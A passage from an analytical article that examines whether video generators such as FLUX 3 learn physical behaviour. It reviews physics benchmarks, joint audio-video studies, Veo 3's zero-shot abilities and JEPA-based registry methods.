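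But Flex-π's developers compute both additions from the same camera images, using other pretrained networks. The gain therefore comes from training the network to represent the scene's geometry and objects explicitly, with help from what those other networks had learned. This is closer to the reasoning behind REPA and Self-Flow, which improve how a model represents data it already has, than to the claim that sound reveals what a camera misses.

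Footage of hands at work may also explain much of FLUX-mimic's success. *ZimaBlue* (2026) pretrains another controller on large amounts of first-person video of people at work, and reports much better results on tasks the robot was not specifically trained for. This suggests that the amount of manipulation footage in a backbone's training data can matter a great deal, with or without sound.

Chisari and colleagues compared FLUX-mimic only with π0.5 and the single-task policies, so their paper cannot show whether FLUX 3 is a better foundation than other video models, let alone whether audio made it better. They could have narrowed down the explanations by training the same action expert on Cosmos-Predict2 or Wan2.2, after training that backbone on the same industrial footage.

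Comparisons with π0.5, which dates from 2025, are also becoming less informative. Newer vision-language-action models learn from videos of people and from robots' failed attempts as well as from successful demonstrations. As these controllers train on more video, they differ from video-action models less in the kind of data they use and more in whether the network has to predict future frames.

Sound might matter more if the robot had a microphone. With the Franka hands, FLUX-mimic had its lowest success rate on the cable task, where the robot has to press a cable into three clips. A hand can hide a clip from the cameras, but a click would indicate that the cable is in place. If BFL's argument is right, a backbone trained on video with sound should learn to use this click from fewer demonstrations than one trained on silent video.

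## Whether video generators learn how the physical world behaves

Black Forest Labs (BFL) titled its launch announcement "Real World Models". In a companion post on robotics, it stated the premise behind the phrase, that "learning to render the world accurately means learning how the world behaves". If "accurately" covers every speed, weight and collision, this is true almost by definition. BFL needs the stronger claim that training a network to produce convincing video also teaches it how things behave. Physics is a good test of that claim because the right answer doesn't depend on what viewers like.

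Black Forest Labs reported preference votes but no physics score when it released FLUX 3 Video in August. Four physics benchmarks that other researchers published between May and October 2026 don't include the model either, so the evidence comes from other video generators.

### Learning from simulated physics

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on simulated clips of simple objects that move and collide according to known laws. The generators predicted motion almost perfectly when the test clips stayed within the training range, for example of ball speeds. Outside that range they failed, and larger models and more data did not solve the problem. Scaling did help with new combinations of familiar elements.

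The generators seemed to imitate the closest training example instead of applying a rule. A network that had learned that a ball keeps rolling at constant speed should not fail at an unfamiliar speed. When an object resembled different training examples in different ways, the generators gave most weight to colour, then to size, speed and shape.

These were toy worlds. Everyday scenes rarely fall outside the range covered by millions of hours of training video, so FLUX 3 could animate a kitchen convincingly from a huge store of examples without having learned general physical laws. Unusual situations would show whether it had learned them.

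Training on many more simulated tasks has had mixed results. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) describe a suite of more than 10 million synthetic clips from 200 tasks, many of them about physical reasoning. VBVR-Wan2.2 is the open video generator Wan2.2 with further training on this suite. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 40 physics tasks. The extra training raised the average score only from 35.7 to 37.8 out of 100. The score rose from 0 to 95.8 on light reflection but fell from 85.7 to 0 on a bouncing ball. The bouncing-ball score fell because the retrained model's clips failed a check that the objects stay intact and identifiable.

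### Comparing generated clips with filmed experiments

Motamed, Culp and colleagues built the Physics-IQ benchmark from 66 real experiments with solids, liquids, heat, light and magnets. In one, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles. A video generator receives a description and either a single frame or the first three seconds of footage, and must generate the next five seconds. Software then compares the result with the real footage.

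In the revised version by Rädsch and colleagues, three of the four measures compare where, when and how much things move. An overlap of 1 means that the generated movement matches the real movement exactly, and 0 means that the two have nothing in common. The fourth measure is the pixel error. Real experiments never repeat exactly, so the score is relative to how well the two real takes match each other:

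s = ¼ · (o₁/r₁ + o₂/r₂ + o₃/r₃ + eᵣ/e)

Here o₁ to o₃ are the overlaps between the generated clip and the first take, and r₁ to r₃ are the overlaps between the two takes. e is the generated clip's pixel error, and eᵣ is the error between the two takes. Each ratio is capped at 1.

Suppose a clip has overlaps of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, compared with 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 for the real takes, and four times their pixel error. Its score is ¼ · (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.25), or about 44 out of 100. That is close to the best published result for an unmodified generator that starts from a single image. The two highest scores in the table come from *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), a paper on improving the physics of video generators. The others come from Rädsch and colleagues.

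| Model | Physics-IQ Verified, from one image |
|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 42.7 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 25.3 |

Even the best model matches real footage less than half as well as two real takes match each other. The models' ranking is uncertain, because prompt wording can affect scores as much as the choice of model. In *World Models Need a Physical Registry*, Cosmos 3 Nano scored 30.2 with ordinary prompts and 37.3 with expanded ones, and the score for Cosmos 3 Super also comes from expanded prompts.

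Rädsch and colleagues found that 69 of the original 198 test clips had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. Correcting these faults changed the ranking.

A hosted model can also change between tests. With the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 and 15.7 in April 2026.

Motamed and colleagues found that how realistic a video looks has little to do with how physically accurate it is. Newer scores fit that finding at least loosely. MiniMax H3 led Artificial Analysis' October image-to-video leaderboard but scored below Cosmos 3 Super on Physics-IQ Verified.

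A generated video scored against a single real recording can lose points for showing a different but plausible outcome, such as a spinning coin falling the other way. Scoring by pixel similarity alone can also rank the models with the most accurate motion last. *RigidBench* (2026), a test of how rigid objects move, measured both pixel similarity and the error in each object's path through space for eight models on the same 100 examples. The two versions of Seedance 2.0 had the smallest path errors but the lowest pixel similarity, while Wan 2.2 had the highest pixel similarity.

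### Measuring physical laws

Gao and colleagues avoid reference videos altogether. Each of their 40 tasks starts from a picture of an experiment, and software tracks the objects in the generated clip to see whether they obey the relevant law. The team chose relationships in which unknown scales cancel out. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at its starting height should satisfy

H / R = 1/4

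where H is the greatest height and R the horizontal distance. The ratio is the same for a marble and a cannonball, so the software can measure both lengths in pixels without knowing their real size.

Gao and colleagues tested eight models, with four clips per model for each task. Seedance 2.5 came first with an average of 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.9 and Cosmos 3 Super with 42.5. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

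| Task | What should happen | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Connected vessels | The liquid settles at one level | 93.1–99.0 |
| Light reflection | The ray leaves at the angle at which it arrived | 0–96.2 |
| Free fall | Distance grows with the square of time | 18.0–34.5 |
| Collision of equal masses | Momentum stays the same | 5.0–26.1 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | The water level drops when the stone sinks | 0–15.0 |

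The models did well at showing a liquid at rest, which looks the same in many training clips. They did much worse when moving objects had to obey a physical law.

The free-fall clips averaged 26.6 in total, but up to 15 points of each score came from a visual consistency check, and every clip earned at least 80% of those points. The physics part must therefore have averaged only 14 to 17 out of 100. The test also ignores the overall speed of the fall, so a ball that dropped as slowly as on the Moon would pass as long as it fell four times as far in twice the time. Low scores therefore mean that the balls speed up in the wrong way, or not at all.

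The correct answer to the ice task, that the water level falls, is less familiar. While the ice floats, it carries the stone and displaces enough water to support the weight of both. Once the stone sinks, it displaces only its own volume. All eight models scored zero on the physics of this task, and their few points came from the consistency check.

To validate the software, Gao and colleagues ran it on 480 animations that followed the laws exactly, which scored 97.5 on average. It is less dependable on generated clips, where it agreed with a human rater's ordering of two clips 52% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 57% of the time, counting ties. The very low scores are good evidence of failure, but the three-point gap between Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3 is weak evidence of a real difference.

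#### Errors that people miss

Human ratings suggest that many physical mistakes in generated video don't look wrong to people, which weakens BFL's argument that a video model has to learn contact, weight and motion because mistakes in them are noticeable. For *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its models, annotators answered yes-or-no questions about generated clips and real footage. On questions about physical laws, they gave favourable answers 85.4% of the time for Cosmos 3 Super and 90.5% for real footage. They thus judged the model's clips to be almost as physically plausible as real footage, although the model scores about 42 on both Physics-IQ Verified and Gao's tasks.

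The contrast weakens BFL's argument, although the prompts differ and scenes of driving or factory work may be easier than laboratory experiments. If viewers can't see that a ball accelerates wrongly, a model can make videos that look right without having learned how things fall. Such a mistake may also add little to the training error.

### Does the sound fit the event?

If picture and sound are evidence about one reality, a model that generates both should get their physical connection right. In *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models on 268 prompts. In one prompt, an alarm clock rings inside a foam-lined box, and the ringing should become quieter and more muffled. Three people judged each clip against a list of statements written for its prompt. A clip passed a category only if most of the judges agreed with every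 statement in that category.

| Model | Picture obeys physics | Sound obeys physics | Picture and sound fit the same event | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 84% | 77% | 75% | 66% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 72% | 49% | 56% | 34% |
| Veo 3.1 | 52% | 43% | 42% | 22% |
| LTX-2.3 | 30% | 21% | 24% | 10% |
| Ovi 1.1 | 13% | 9% | 8% | 2% |

All of these models generate sound and picture together, so joint generation evidently doesn't guarantee physical coherence. Their results also vary widely, which suggests that training data, size and tuning matter a lot.

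Changing scenes were harder to generate correctly than unchanging ones. Seedance 2.0 passed all three physical categories in 73% of clips of unchanging scenes, but in only 55% of clips where an action had to alter the sound, such as a hand turning up a volume knob. Veo 3.1 fell from 32% to 12%. This matters for BFL's argument because sound should reveal the most about cause and effect when an action has an audible result.

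Cui and colleagues also wrote 53 prompts that deliberately break the rules, such as a cat that opens its mouth and barks like a dog. Seedance 2.0 produced the requested violation in 21% of clips. One explanation is that it has learned the normal links between sight and sound too firmly to depart from them, but it may also be bad at following strange instructions. Either way, a model that had learned what causes a sound separately from which sights and sounds usually occur together should be better at swapping one sound for another.

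At launch, Black Forest Labs described FLUX 3 as particularly strong at associating sounds with physical events, but it gave no measurement of this. Cui and colleagues ran their tests before FLUX 3 existed.

#### Two separate guesses

When a prompt is detailed, such as one asking for an electric guitar, picture and sound can match because each follows the prompt, even if neither influences the other. *Beyond Co-Generation* therefore used vague prompts, such as one for a person playing a musical instrument, and generated 100 clips per prompt with each of four open models. Separate classifiers then identified the instrument in the picture and the one in the soundtrack.

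Some matches happen by chance, as they did in half the clips from the two independent generators in the hammer example. The team measured the chance level by pairing each clip's video with the soundtrack of another clip made from the same prompt. For most models, real pairs agreed barely more often than shuffled pairs.

The team also tested whether picture and sound agreed in the models' internal features and diverged only in the final output. They trained linear probes to predict the instrument from the video tokens and from the audio tokens at different layers and stages of generation. When the prompt was vague, the video and audio predictions also agreed at close to the chance level. The team therefore found little sign that a single internal representation determined the instrument in both picture and sound.

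Blocking attention between audio and video reduced how well the two matched in LTX-2 and LTX-2.3, so those models do pass some information between modalities. Blocking it barely affected the match in JavisDiT++, even though that model processes audio and video tokens in one sequence. A shared sequence lets a network link the modalities, but with ordinary training it may learn to do so very little.

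This is the most direct evidence against BFL's inference that joint training produces a common representation. The test covered four open models, all weaker than the leading products, so the result may not apply to FLUX 3. Anyone with access to FLUX 3 Video could repeat the part of the test that uses only finished clips.

### Abilities that nobody trained

Tasks far removed from filmmaking provide better evidence for BFL's premise. In *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction and treated the video it generated as its answer. Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges, simulate tool use and solve simple mazes, although Google had not trained it specifically for these tasks. "Zero-shot" means performing a task without examples of it or extra training.

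Veo 3 seems to have learned something general about objects and space, since a network that only stored typical film scenes would be unlikely to manage such a range of tasks. To move a marker through a maze, for example, the model has to keep the walls in place and stop the marker from passing through them.

These results don't show how far that knowledge extends. Google hasn't published the training data, which may contain similar puzzles. Veo 3 comes with a language model that rewrites prompts and could contribute to some of the answers. Success in some attempts is also a lower standard than reliability. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, the newer Veo 3.1 produced physically correct pictures in only about half its clips.

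Veo 3 generates both video and sound, but Wiedemer and colleagues didn't compare it with a silent version, so their results don't show whether audio contributed.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to the whole approach. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) argues that a world model should predict an abstract description of the future rather than every visible detail, because much of a scene is unpredictable and irrelevant to any decision. A driver needs to know where the next car will be, but not how each leaf on a roadside tree will flutter.

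V-JEPA, a line of models from Meta, applies this idea. During training, part of each video is missing from the input. One network turns the visible part into features, and another uses them to predict the features of the missing part. Training compares the prediction with features computed from the actual footage, so the model doesn't have to generate pixels and can ignore details such as the leaves.

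Flow matching avoids the problem in one version of LeCun's objection, a blurry average of possible futures, because it generates video in small steps. But a flow model still has to use some of its capacity on details such as the movement of leaves. So does FLUX 3, because its compressed codes keep much of the visible detail.

*Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (Garrido et al., 2025) gives evidence for LeCun's side. Garrido and colleagues showed models pairs of clips, one possible and one in which something impossible happens, such as an object vanishing while behind a screen. A model that has learned how objects behave should make larger prediction errors on the impossible clip. V-JEPA usually did, while a model that predicts pixels performed closer to chance. That model was not a large modern video generator, so the result doesn't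 settle how FLUX 3 would do.

#### BFL's reply

Black Forest Labs accepts part of the criticism. It writes that generative models have produced more tangled representations than specialised methods, and that this limits their usefulness for tasks that require an understanding of the world. To address this, it combines the two approaches in Self-Flow, which trains one network both to generate and to form good representations.

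Self-Flow's second task is close to V-JEPA's. The student predicts the features that a teacher computes from a cleaner version of the same clip, just as V-JEPA predicts the features of footage missing from its input. But Self-Flow's teacher gets a less noisy input rather than a view of the future, and the student still has to learn the velocity of every token, including those that show leaves.

The evidence for BFL's reply is that Self-Flow improved both generation scores and success at simulated robot tasks. This shows that the two goals can support each other, but neither measure tests physics. The linear probes in the Self-Flow paper measured whether features identify objects in photographs, which a network could do well without knowing how those objects fall.

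#### A forecast inside the generator

*World Models Need a Physical Registry* combines the two approaches more directly. It adds a small set of tokens, called a registry, to flow-matching video generators. A frozen JEPA model predicts the features of later frames from the first frame, and these predictions fill the registry. The transformer then processes the registry and video tokens together. Training also encourages the registry to match the JEPA features of the actual clip.

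The team compared several ways to use the same JEPA model on Physics-IQ Verified, starting each clip from a single image:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 41.3 |
| REPA, which aligns the video features directly | 41.8 |
| Registry filled with the forecast | 45.0 |
| Registry filled with the forecast and trained to match the future | 51.2 |

These scores are higher than the models would reach on new experiments, because the team trained on the middle camera's view of each experiment and tested on the left and right views. When they trained on other videos instead, every generator they tried still improved, but by less. Cosmos 3 Nano improved from 37.3 to 43.6 with expanded prompts, slightly above the result for Cosmos 3 Super, which has four times as many parameters.

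This result supports both LeCun's view that forecasts of abstract features contain physical information that video generators lack, and BFL's view that a generator can use such features without giving up video. It is less favourable to BFL's Self-Flow, because the forecasts came from a separate frozen network, which Self-Flow is meant to make unnecessary. In BFL's tests, aligning a generator with V-JEPA 2 had made its videos worse, but those tests were run without a registry and judged the videos by Fréchet distance, which doesn't measure physical accuracy.

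The same team found that generators sometimes produce the wrong future even when they could produce the right one. They started ten versions of each clip from different noise and used the registry to select one before it was finished. This raised the score of Cosmos 2.5, an older NVIDIA model, from 33.7 to 39.1. A user who makes only one clip would often miss the generator's better predictions.

### Joint training compared with video alone

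Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3 led Gao's ranking, and both can generate sound. But the ranking compares finished products, so it can't isolate the effect of joint training on physics. The preference ratings had the same limitation for quality.

Two studies compared training with and without sound. In one, by Wu and colleagues, an automatic physics rater scored the model trained with sound slightly higher. The gain was 2.6% for clips with closely synchronised events and 1.0% for landscapes, where sound gives less information about what is moving. The differences in captions described earlier could explain part of the gain.

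Wu and colleagues also tried two ways of connecting audio and video. Their main design processed audio and video tokens in one shared attention operation. The alternative kept separate attention for each modality and added a link to pass information between them. The main design scored 4.36 on physics and the alternative 4.35, compared with 4.27 for video alone. If learning from sound did help, it helped almost equally with the looser connection, so the result doesn't particularly support BFL's choice of a single shared network.

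*Cosmos 3* reports the other comparison. NVIDIA's researchers continued training two copies of Cosmos 3 Nano from the same starting point for 20,000 steps, one on video alone and the other on the same video data with audio. They judged only the videos, using the PAIBench benchmark. The overall score was half a point higher with audio, at 79.1 against 78.6 for clips made from text and 82.2 against 81.7 for clips that started from an image.

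For physics scenes that started from an image, however, the score was slightly lower with audio, at 94.8 against 95.1. The gain was larger for robot scenes, from 82.0 to 84.2. NVIDIA's researchers conclude that audio doesn't harm video and may help a little. One pair of training runs can't support a stronger conclusion, and physics scores on PAIBench were already around 95, which leaves little room to show an improvement.

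Neither study measured whether objects in the clips obeyed physical laws. Wu and colleagues relied on an automatic judgement of plausibility, and a score of 95 on PAIBench is hard to reconcile with the results on free fall. BFL has published no such comparison for FLUX 3.
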